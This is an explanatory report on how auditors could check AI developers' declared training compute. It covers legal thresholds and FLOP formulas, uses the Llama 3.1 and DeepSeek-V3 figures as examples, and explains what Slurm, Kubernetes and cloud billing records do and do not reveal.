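# Auditing cloud scheduler records and accelerator logs to verify declared training compute

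## Training compute, cloud providers and the records they keep

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Laws in the European Union and some US states attach duties to models above a certain amount. The companies that build the largest models therefore have to calculate their training compute, and the authorities mostly accept their figures without checking them. An auditor could check the figures against records from the data centre where the training ran. Its operator records who was allocated which machines and for how long, and often how hard the machines worked, chiefly for billing and finding faults. The value of these records as evidence depends on what each contains, who writes it and who could change it.

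### Training, inference and the machines

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers. Training sets these numbers by running examples through the model, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, adjusting the numbers slightly, and repeating this for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model to compute an answer, during which the numbers stay fixed. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, so the same chips can do either, and an outsider cannot tell which is happening just from knowing that the chips are there.

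Developers train AI models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPUs. One accelerator is far too slow to train a large model, so developers use a cluster, which is thousands of accelerators connected by a fast network and working on a single job. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of what cloud companies could contribute to AI regulation, describes data centres with tens of thousands of accelerators as the usual setting for advanced models.

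Developers declare training compute in FLOP, which is also the unit used in law. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a rate.) Cloud providers typically bill by the chip-hour, which is one accelerator allocated for one hour, whether or not it is busy. A company that reserves 1,000 accelerators for a day has therefore used 24,000 chip-hours even if its software crashed in the first minute and did almost no arithmetic. Converting chip-hours to FLOP requires the accelerator's peak arithmetic rate and the job's utilisation, the share of that peak rate the job achieves.

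### Who is who

The developer is the company that designs and trains the model, and the provider is the company that operates the data centre and its accelerators. Many developers rent accelerators from a provider because a large cluster costs a great deal upfront. EU law uses "provider" for the company that puts a model on the market, but this report follows the cloud industry's usage.

Some companies train models on accelerators they operate themselves. These integrated developers are harder to audit because no invoice passes between two companies, and no second company has its own reasons to keep an accurate count of usage. Heim and colleagues argue that rules on providers should cover integrated developers too, since an AI company could otherwise avoid the rules by classifying its usage as internal. That exception would cover a lot of activity. In 2024 they observed that the most advanced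 research took place at or with the hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest data centres, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

An auditor is anyone outside the organization that made the declaration who checks it. This could be a regulator's staff, a private firm or, one day, another state's inspectors acting under a treaty. The law authorizing an audit determines what the auditor may demand to see.

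### Why developers have to count

Legislators use training compute because it roughly indicates what a model can do and, unlike capability, can be expressed as a single number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical mechanisms for enforcing AI rules, adds two practical reasons: large training runs need buildings and power that are hard to hide, and governments can restrict access to the chips.

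The lowest threshold now in force is in Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The model is then classed as one "with systemic risk", and its developer must assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents. The total is cumulative. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, it includes pre-training (the long first phase on a broad body of data), later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Synthetic data usually comes from running an existing model, so some work that an engineer would class as inference counts towards the threshold.

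The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure by itself, through a delegated act, and pressure to do so has grown. Ansari notes that the compute behind frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months while the threshold stayed the same, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which follows the amended Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25.

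California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, a state law of September 2025 (text in the policy archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), applies to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. The developer must publish a report when it releases the model, but SB 53 does not list the compute figure among the report's required contents. Declarations in California are therefore often implicit. A company that releases a large model without such a report is in effect claiming that it used less than 10^26 operations, and outsiders do not see the calculation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend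 by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition, and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify which developers it covers.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was a more direct federal rule. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government, or above 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Cloud providers were to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

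These rules all lack a way to check what developers report. Ansari's survey of the EU, the US and the UK concludes that none of the three has independent technical means to verify that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Two years earlier, Heim and colleagues made much the same complaint and warned that developers had growing incentives to obscure their figures. The gap has become more pressing in Europe. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Such a request can compel a developer to hand over documents, but the documents are still the developer's own. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on an open letter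 in which several civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute use.

### An invented provider and its customer

Suppose a provider operates 100,000 H100 accelerators and rents them to many customers. One customer, a developer, declares that it trained a model in a 60-day run on 16,000 of them, at 40% utilisation. Multiplying the number of chips by the rate each sustained and by the duration gives about 3.3 x 10^25 FLOP. Any fine-tuning or synthetic data generation would add to this total.

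The run is more than three times the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one. With the same chips at the same utilisation, it would have reached the European threshold after about 18 days. It used 23 million of the 144 million chip-hours that the whole fleet offers in 60 days. The other 84,000 accelerators do not appear in the declaration, and about 49,000 of them at 40% utilisation would be enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in the same two months.

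Electricity meters are already in place and outside the customer's control. Under the AI Act annex reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can also use estimated energy consumption as one substitute for a FLOP count when deciding whether to designate a model. But a large provider's meter measures the combined load of all its customers. An H100 of the type used in large clusters draws up to 700 watts, so the invented fleet would need up to 70 megawatts for its accelerators alone, including about 11 for the declared run. If the customer had used only 8,000 accelerators while somebody else ran weather simulations on the other 8,000, the total could look much the same. Ansari notes that power data alone cannot separate AI training from climate models, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Smaller runs would be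 too small to detect in the total. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day to train by Ansari's figures, an average of 150 kilowatts, or a fifth of one per cent of this fleet's load. Meter readings can rule out some claims, since a site that never drew more than 5 megawatts cannot have hosted the declared run, but confirming that the run took place at the stated size requires evidence from inside the data centre.

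### The records inside the data centre

Four layers of records matter for the purpose:

- Contract and billing records: the provider's sales and finance departments write them, with the help of software that meters what each customer rents.
- Scheduler records: the scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which machines and when, logs its decisions as it makes them.
- Job accounting records: a database attached to the scheduler stores an entry for each job, with the user, the machines, the start and the end.
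- Telemetry: monitoring software on the machines collects measurements from the hardware while it runs, such as power, memory use and activity counters.

Heim and colleagues hold that every cloud provider has at least billing information and some basic technical data on how customers use its hardware, and that this is probably enough to estimate a job's type and how much compute it used. They add that a provider cannot establish finer details, such as what data went into a model, without access to the customer's code and data. Ansari rates providers' metadata and billing records as deployable now, but notes that each provider sees only its own machines. A developer that splits training between providers, or between a provider and its own hardware, therefore leaves only a partial record in each place.

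Who keeps the records also depends on the kind of rental. A provider that runs one cluster shared by all its customers operates the scheduler itself. Customers who rent whole machines for months often install their own scheduler, so the company whose declaration is being checked holds the scheduler and job accounting records. The provider then has only the contract, the bill and whatever it can measure from outside the customer's software.

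### Three things an auditor might want to know

"Verifying training compute" can mean three different tasks, and a record that is excellent for one of them may be nearly useless for another.

The most modest task is to check whether the declared run was as large as the developer stated. Here the auditor knows what to look for: one customer using 16,000 accelerators for 60 days at 40% utilisation. Allocation records can confirm the number of machines and the dates. Evidence of utilisation must come from another source, because a job that ran at 20% for the same 60 days would leave the same entries in the bill and the accounting database but perform half the FLOP. Overstatements deserve attention as well as understatements, because chip-hours that the declared run did not need could have been used for something else.

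Checking whether any undeclared training run took place is a much larger task. The auditor has no declaration to guide the search, so they have to start with the whole fleet and account for the other 121 million chip-hours, most of which belong to customers with nothing to declare. Perfect records of the 16,000 accelerators help very little with this. The auditor needs a complete list of the provider's machines and a way to tell training from other work on each of them, preferably without reading anyone's data.

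Job records and contracts may not show who was behind each job. A job accounting record contains a user name or an account number, and a contract names a company, which may be a subsidiary or a shell. Suppose a second customer of the invented provider rented 8,000 accelerators over the same 60 days, had the same owner as the first, and worked on the same model at the same utilisation. Both customers' records could be accurate, and the declared total would still be a third too low. Hardware measurements offer little help in establishing ownership. Ansari describes a remedy that banks use, "know your customer" checks, in which the provider establishes who ultimately owns a client, who its key people are and what it wants the machines for. Executive Order 14110 would have required identity checks of that general kind only for foreign customers, so it would not have covered a purely domestic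 arrangement like this one.

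## How declared training compute is calculated

Declared training compute is nearly always an estimate. The developer calculates it either from the size of the model and its training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The two results should roughly agree. An auditor can directly check only the hardware calculation, because the cloud provider also records chip counts and run times.

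### What the figure claims

A figure such as 3.3 x 10^25 FLOP is hard to interpret unless the developer has decided which activities it covers and which operations count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address both questions for the AI Act. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

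A developer may have to calculate training compute under two definitions. For an ordinary general-purpose model, training compute is only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. To test whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP, the developer must use a broader cumulative total that includes work such as generating training data. A developer could therefore honestly report two different figures for the same model.

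The declared figure may also be a forecast. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission notes that developers can learn this before training ends, since they plan large runs and reserve the chips in advance. An auditor who checks such a notification against the records of the finished run is comparing planned compute with the compute actually used.

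### Counting from the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass the model computes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. In the backward pass the software works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations. As *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of analysing how models scale, sets out, 2 operations forward and 4 backward make 6 per parameter and token:

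C ≈ 6 x P x D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a developer ran 61 billion tokens through the model 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

The formula suits dense transformers, the standard type of language model in which every parameter is used for every token. It leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which is small for short passages but grows with the square of their length. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training, says the factor is typically between 5 and 8 and uses 6 as its baseline.

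Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. For these models, P should count only the active parameters, those used for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and calculates 1.3 x 10^24 FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 x 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model far above the European threshold.

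A provider's bills and scheduler logs don't include the number of parameters (P) or the number of training tokens (D). If the developer publishes the model, outsiders can count its parameters, but they still have to trust the developer's figure for the number of tokens.

### Counting from the hardware

The second formula multiplies four quantities:

C = N x L x H x U

Training compute is N x L x H x U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak rate in FLOP/s and U is the utilisation. For the invented customer's run, this gives 16,000 x 5.18 million seconds x 989 trillion FLOP/s x 0.40, or 3.3 x 10^25 FLOP. The Commission also uses 989 trillion FLOP/s as the peak rate for an H100. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

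A provider's allocation records contain N and L, and the chip's data sheet gives H. Utilisation is harder to determine because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes a tool for modelling machine-learning infrastructure, also lists uneven workloads, pauses to save progress and slowdowns from heat as causes of low utilisation. Activity counters on the chips provide some evidence of utilisation.

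Developers usually derive utilisation from training speed, and engineers call the result model FLOPs utilisation. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates it for Meta's LLaMA 65B, which processed about 380 tokens per second on each Nvidia A100 chip. At six operations per parameter per token, a 65-billion-parameter model running at that speed performs about 1.5 x 10^14 FLOP/s on each chip, about half the chip's peak. The paper's more exact figure is 49.5%.

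A utilisation figure derived from training speed already depends on the parameter count (P) and the number of training tokens (D), so multiplying it by the chip-hours and the peak rate gives back 6 x P x D and does not independently check the declared figure. An auditor without separate evidence of utilisation can still divide 6 x P x D by the most computation the chips could have done in the recorded time, and judge whether the implied utilisation is believable.

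### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Two well-documented models show what a believable result looks like. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B lists 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. Meta's launch announcement puts the training data at "over 15 trillion tokens", and the notes page *Llama 3.1* gives the more precise figure of 15.6 trillion. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same peak 16-bit speed.

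| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 (pre-training) |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion of 671 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| 6 x P x D | 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million |
| Maximum at 16-bit peak | 1.1 x 10^26 FLOP | 9.5 x 10^24 FLOP |
| Implied utilisation | 35% | 35% |

The result for Llama agrees with the training budget of 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP that Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The implied utilisation is lower than the 38–43% in the same paper, mostly because of interruptions. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta achieved in the main stage on 16,384 chips, the run needed about 26 million chip-hours. Interruptions took up less than 10% of the time, which raises the total to at most 29 million. The rest of the difference may come from work after pre-training,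 because the model card's chip-hours cover all training while its token count covers only pre-training.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours for all training stages with Meta's 30.84 million for Llama, and mentions that some people doubt the smaller number. The arithmetic doesn't support that doubt, because DeepSeek-V3 used about 11 times fewer chip-hours and needed about 11.5 times fewer operations, since so few of its parameters are active. However, DeepSeek supplied both the token count and the chip-hours, so it could have invented a pair that matched. Both companies also say the clusters are their own, so there is no outside provider's invoice to check.

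Comparing the calculated compute with the most the chips could have done catches gross errors. If DeepSeek-V3 had used all 671 billion parameters on every token, training it would have taken 6 x 10^25 FLOP, more than six times what its chips could have done at their 16-bit peak.

A newer report on the further training of existing frontier models, *Thomson* (2026), applies the Commission's hardware formula to each stage. Its largest model used about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's B200 and, by the report's own estimate, 4.6 x 10^23 FLOP. That implies an average utilisation of 65%, with 85% in one stage. These figures are high compared with Meta's, and an auditor would want to know whether they measure the arithmetic performed or only the share of time the chips were busy. Assuming 30% utilisation for every stage would have given a total less than half as large from the same chip-hours.

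### Peak rates, recomputation and restarts

An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision, so DeepSeek-V3's total is 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP even though DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the training. Its utilisation is 35% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak. Multiplying a utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak by the 8-bit peak would double the invented run's total from 3.3 x 10^25 to 6.6 x 10^25.

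Nvidia's data sheets add to the confusion by also listing a doubled 16-bit rate, which applies to tables where half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. Study notes on Llama at aarnphm.pages.dev list the H100's 16-bit peak as 1,978 trillion FLOP/s, twice the Commission's value.

Precision also affects what allocation records can rule out. At full 16-bit speed for all 60 days, the invented customer's 16,000 chips could have done at most 8.2 x 10^25 FLOP, which is below the Californian threshold of 10^26. At full 8-bit speed, the maximum is 1.6 x 10^26 FLOP, which is above it. No real run comes close to full speed, but an auditor who wants a strict upper limit needs to know which precision the customer used.

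Recomputation creates a smaller difference. To save memory, training software can discard intermediate results and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations per parameter and token, so the chips perform 8 instead of 6. *MLSYSIM* reports that Google's PaLM, a large language model from 2022, reached 57.8% utilisation counting every operation the hardware performed and 46.2% counting only those the model required, and it attributes part of the gap to recomputation. The Commission lets developers leave recomputation out, so an accurate declaration for a run like PaLM's could be a fifth below an accurate hardware measurement.

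Restarts can also make an estimate based on chip-hours higher than one based on tokens. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama, about one every three hours. After a failure, the job returns to its last saved copy and repeats the work done since. The repeated steps use chip-hours and perform real operations, but they do not add to the 15.6 trillion tokens. If Meta had calculated compute from all its chip-hours at the 41% utilization it measured in the main stage, the result would have been 4.5 x 10^25 FLOP, 19% above its own figure. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks, so the size of this effect varies between runs.

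### What belongs in the count

Disagreements over which compute to count can change the total much more than any of these technical choices. The Commission's general rule is that developers should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but it exempts several kinds of work, some of which use a lot of compute.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a broader count. They propose seven principles:

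1. Count everything the developer spends on a project, including work that does not lead directly to the final model.
2. Exclude the compute behind open models and data that others provide for free.
3. Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, if it does not also make the model more capable.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check.
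6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

The two approaches differ on several activities:

| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Exempt if only people learned from them | Count, with grey areas for basic research |
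| Training a teacher model for distillation | Exempt | Counts |
| Recomputation | Exempt | Counts |
| Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Counts | Exempt if it adds no capability |
| Building on another developer's open model | Original training counts | Original training exempt |

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another (the teacher), is the main example used to argue for counting compute broadly. DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 cost less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues object that this figure leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3. They expect narrow rules to encourage developers to move more of a project's compute into exempt activities. They also criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers count only end-to-end training and leave out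 discarded branches. The Commission's approach exempts the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute used to run it to produce private training data.

Counting failed experiments as training compute makes an audit easier. A developer's experiments and final run use the same chips under the same account, so an auditor can add up all the chip-hours fairly easily, but has to trust the developer to identify which experiments produced only knowledge. However, research often serves several models, and somebody then has to divide the compute between them. Casper and colleagues concede that some ambiguity will remain and rely on the itemised report to reveal it.

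Reinforcement learning uses inference as part of training. The model produces many attempts at a task, known as rollouts, the software scores them, and the developer trains the model on some or all of them. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2 operations per parameter, which 6 x P x D does not count. If the developer keeps one rollout in eight, each token it trains on takes about 16 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to learn from. The Commission's annex does not mention rollouts by name, but its rule for private synthetic data suggests that all of them count. Under that rule, a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. Serving the finished model to the public is also inference, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of threshold rules, found none that attaches an obligation to inference.

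Later fine-tuning counts towards the original total if the original developer does it or commissions it. Under the Commission's indicative test, a different company that modifies the model takes on its own legal duties if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute, which would be about 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP for the invented customer's model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

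### How large a gap can be honest

The European Commission accepts any estimation method as long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and it expects developers to document their assumptions. For the invented declaration, the permitted range is 2.3 to 4.3 x 10^25 FLOP, a margin of nearly 10^25 FLOP in each direction, which is about as large as the European threshold. A developer that reports 8 x 10^24 FLOP could be over the threshold without breaking the estimation rule.

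One of the Commission's examples assumes 50% utilisation for a model trained for 370,000 H100-hours, which gives 6.5 x 10^23 FLOP. At the 35% utilisation of Llama and DeepSeek-V3, the estimate would be 30% lower, so a developer could use up the margin through this assumption alone.

An auditor should not allow the same tolerance for chip-hours, because the provider knows how many accelerators it allocated and when. Uncertainty about utilisation cannot explain an error in that count. Thirty per cent of the invented run is 6.9 million chip-hours, or 4,800 accelerators for the full 60 days. A gap of that size may have an innocent explanation, but it should be traceable to specific jobs. For example, the technology site Notebookcheck attributed 39.3 million chip-hours to Llama 3.1 405B. That figure was Meta's total for three models and 27% more than the 405B model used. The hours listed in the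 model card for the other two models account for the whole difference.

A developer's and an auditor's FLOP figures can differ by more than 30% without dishonesty if they use different methods. Counting restart time at the full running rate added 19% for Llama, and counting all the hardware's operations, including recomputation, added 25% for PaLM, so both effects together could produce a gap of nearly 50%. A mistaken peak rate doubles the result. Once both sides use the same peak rate, treatment of recomputation and hours, most of the difference should disappear, and a remaining gap of more than 30% needs an explanation.

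A percentage allowance cannot account for work that the developer excluded from the declared total. DeepSeek said that its 2.788 million chip-hours excluded earlier research and test runs, but it did not publish how many chip-hours they used. An auditor who finds such hours in a provider's records needs the developer's list of exempt jobs to check them against.

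## What scheduler and job accounting records show

A data centre's administrative records can supply the number of chips and how long a job held them, which are two of the four quantities in the hardware formula. An auditor who relies on these records needs to know which entries the scheduler creates, how long it keeps them and who controls them.

### One training job in Slurm

Slurm is free scheduling software, maintained by the company SchedMD and common in research computing and AI clusters. SchedMD's manual for *sacct*, the command that reads Slurm's accounting data, lists more than a hundred fields, but an auditor of training compute needs only about fifteen. The table uses the invented customer's job on 2,000 machines, each with eight H100s, as its example. "TRES" stands for trackable resources, meaning anything Slurm counts, such as processors, memory or accelerators.

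| Stage | What happens | What Slurm records |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | An engineer asks for 2,000 machines | User, Account, JobName, Submit (time), ReqTRES (resources requested) |
| Queue | The job waits for free machines | Eligible (when it could first have run), Planned (length of the wait) |
| Allocation | Slurm assigns machines to the job | Start, NodeList (names of the machines), AllocTRES (resources assigned) |
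| Steps | The job launches programs on its machines | A separate entry for each step |
| Failure | A machine breaks down and Slurm ends the job | State NODE_FAIL, FailedNode (name of the machine) |
| Restart | The job returns to the queue and starts again | A new entry with a new Submit time, Restarts (number so far) |
| End | The training program finishes | End, State COMPLETED, ExitCode 0 |

A job can also end as FAILED, CANCELLED, TIMEOUT (it reached its time limit) or OUT_OF_MEMORY. All of these jobs used chip-hours, so an auditor who searched only for completed jobs would miss much of a long training run.

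Restarts are the easiest part of the record to misread. A job that returns to the queue keeps its job number, but Slurm creates a new entry with a new submission time. By default, Slurm's accounting command shows only the most recent entry for each job number, so a job that restarted hundreds of times over 60 days would appear as a single short job submitted near the end of that period. An auditor has to request the duplicate entries as well. Each has its own identifier, so the auditor can add up the separate stretches without counting any of them twice.

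A customer can also keep its machines after a crash and relaunch the training program inside the same allocation. The job then has one long entry, and the restarts appear only as steps. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* explains that the database holds an entry for the whole job and separate entries for its steps, including one for the submitted script. An auditor should therefore request both job and step entries.

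A job may receive different resources from those it requested. An administrator posted the accounting entries for two small test jobs in a SchedMD support ticket, *GPU accounting for AllocTRES is missing GPU subtype for some jobs* (2020). Each job had requested one processor core and one GPU. The second had also requested exclusive use of its machine, so Slurm assigned it all 40 cores and both GPUs. Calculating chip-hours from the second job's request would therefore count only half of the GPU time it occupied.

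### Missing accelerators and deleted entries

Slurm does not record accelerators by default. According to SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*, it always tracks processors, memory, energy and machines, but an administrator has to add GPUs. Ole (2021), in *sacct cannot print GPU usage information*, reported that he could look up the GPU assigned to a running job but could not find it in the database afterwards. SchedMD replied that the scheduler had to be configured to record it.

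If the entry for a large training run omits the number of accelerators, an auditor can usually work it out. The entry still names the machines, so if the job had exclusive use of them and each contained eight accelerators, the auditor can multiply the number of machines by eight. This doesn't work for small jobs that share a machine. The auditor also needs an inventory from the time of the run, because machines are added and removed over time. SchedMD warns that searching for jobs by machine name is unreliable if administrators added or removed machines while jobs were running.

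According to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual for the database's settings, Slurm keeps entries for jobs, steps, reservations and machine outages indefinitely unless an administrator sets a time limit, which can be as short as a few hours. Once a limit is set, Slurm deletes older entries without keeping a copy unless an administrator also turns on archiving. Summary totals of usage can outlast the individual entries and might still confirm how much an account used, but an auditor could no longer tell one large job from many small ones.

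AWS's managed version of Slurm also keeps job accounting records with no time limit by default (the *defaultPurgeTimeInDays* setting), but only "as long as the cluster exists". A customer might close its cluster soon after training to stop paying for it, and an audit could start months later. A rule that relies on these records would therefore have to require an export before the cluster closes.

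### Kubernetes

Kubernetes is the other scheduler an auditor is likely to encounter. It runs programs in containers, which package a program with the other software it needs, and groups containers into pods. A user asks a central server to create a pod, the scheduler chooses a machine, and software on that machine starts the containers. A training run on 2,000 machines might consist of 2,000 pods.

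Kubernetes has no built-in equivalent of Slurm's accounting database. An auditor has to piece together the history of a job from two other records:

- Events are short notices about what happened to a pod, for example that the scheduler assigned it to a machine or that a container crashed. Kubernetes deletes them after one hour by default.
- Audit logs list requests to the central server, with the user, the time and the type of object. They are off until the operator writes a policy on what to log, and the operator decides how long to keep them.

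With the default settings, nearly all the events from a 60-day run would be gone before the run ended, and there would be no audit log. An operator that turns on the audit log may still choose the least detailed level, which omits the contents of each request, including the number of accelerators. Companies that need a long history export the events and the audit log to separate storage, so an auditor depends on a system that each company has set up in its own way.

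Newer tools are designed to record what is running. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) describes software that watches a Kubernetes cluster and writes an inventory entry for each AI workload it recognises. It covers only certain types of workload, and operators choose which parts of the cluster to include. Both of the standard configurations that include it by default are for inference, so operators would have to enable it on a training cluster. NVIDIA added the tool because two machines can run different code under the same container label, which also matters to an auditor. A label such as "latest" can point to a new version at any time.

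### Allocation, activity and purpose

SchedMD's *Frequently Asked Questions* states, "A Slurm job is just a resource allocation." A job's accounting record shows that Slurm reserved certain machines for a certain account between two times, but not whether the accelerators did any work. According to SchedMD's *Generic Resource (GRES) Scheduling*, a suspended job keeps its accelerators, and other jobs cannot use them during the suspension. The database stores the length of the suspension in a separate field, and an auditor should subtract that time before estimating FLOP.

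Some fields measure activity, mainly processor time, memory use and disk traffic. They are a poor guide to accelerator use, because a machine's main processor may do little while its accelerators do most of the arithmetic. Another field records energy, but it reflects a job's real consumption only if no other job shared its machines. A zero in the activity fields may mean that the system failed to collect the data. Counters on the accelerators give much better evidence of utilisation.

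A job's purpose is even harder to determine, because most of the descriptive fields contain whatever the user typed. Slurm accepts "weather-test" or "pretrain-final" as a job name, regardless of what the job does. SchedMD describes another label, used to group jobs across accounts, as an "arbitrary string". A misleading name is not necessarily dishonest, since engineers copy old scripts and forget to change the name, and one allocation can contain thousands of steps with different purposes. Auditors can use names to find jobs to ask about, but not to establish what a job did.

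The submitted script is better evidence because it contains the commands that started the job. Slurm can store scripts if an administrator turns the feature on, but they take up space and may reveal confidential details. Ole points out in *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05* that a recent version lets administrators delete scripts while keeping the job entries. A cluster that uses this option will lose evidence of what a job did before it loses evidence of how large the job was.

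### Who runs the scheduler

Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways of renting out whole machines, which differ in what the provider can record about the customer. In the first, the provider keeps a layer of its own software underneath the customer's, which lets it manage the machine and take some measurements. In the second, called "bare metal", the customer is responsible for all the software and the provider controls only the network and the building. Heim and colleagues consider it difficult to collect readings of accelerator activity from bare-metal machines.

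If a bare-metal customer runs its own scheduler, the provider's records may show only one rental of 16,000 accelerators, with its start and end dates. Those records would be the same whether the customer trained one model, trained twenty or left the machines idle.

Google Cloud's *Audit Logging* lists what the company logs for Cluster Director, its service for setting up and managing clusters. Creating, changing or deleting a cluster produces an entry in Google's administrative log, so the provider has its own evidence of when a cluster existed and who set it up. An early version of the service also logs the creation and deletion of "machine learning runs", but only when somebody uses that function, so an auditor can't treat missing entries as evidence that no run took place.

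When one company is both the AI developer and the compute provider, it controls the machine inventory, the scheduler, the job entries and any internal bill. Heim and colleagues warn that the two sides of such a company have an incentive to collude, and suggest whistleblower protection or direct inspections by the regulator. An inspector could at least count the machines and compare the total with the scheduler's list.

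### What providers already collect

Heim and colleagues studied what cloud providers know about their customers, using the companies' privacy policies, other public information and six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They sort the data into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Already collected? | Can a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
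| Billing data | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster-level data | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | By changing the job, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node-level data | Activity of an accelerator's cores and memory | By some providers | By changing the job, probably at a cost in performance |
| Workload data | Code, training data, settings | No | Unclear |

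Billing data is the most useful for checking chip-hours. Providers charge for on-demand machines by the second or hour and for reserved machines by the day or month, so they have a commercial reason to count accurately. A customer would notice an inflated bill, and the provider would lose money on one that was too low. The last column of the table covers only distortion by customers, but the provider could also alter its records.

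Heim and colleagues interviewed six companies, both large and small. They report that providers often already collect cluster-level and node-level measurements to understand their customers' jobs and improve the service. The sample is small, and the researchers had to rely on what the companies told them. They also note that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage, so a regulator that wanted to depend on billing data would first need to learn them from each provider.

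### Theoretical and empirical compute budgets

Heim and colleagues call the computation available to a customer its compute budget, which the customer can use for one large training run, several small ones, inference or nothing. A theoretical budget estimates this amount by multiplying the peak rate of the allocated chips by the time the customer had them and by an assumed utilisation. An empirical budget replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements from the hardware, such as the activity of each accelerator's cores. Slurm entries and bills are enough for a theoretical budget but not for an empirical one.

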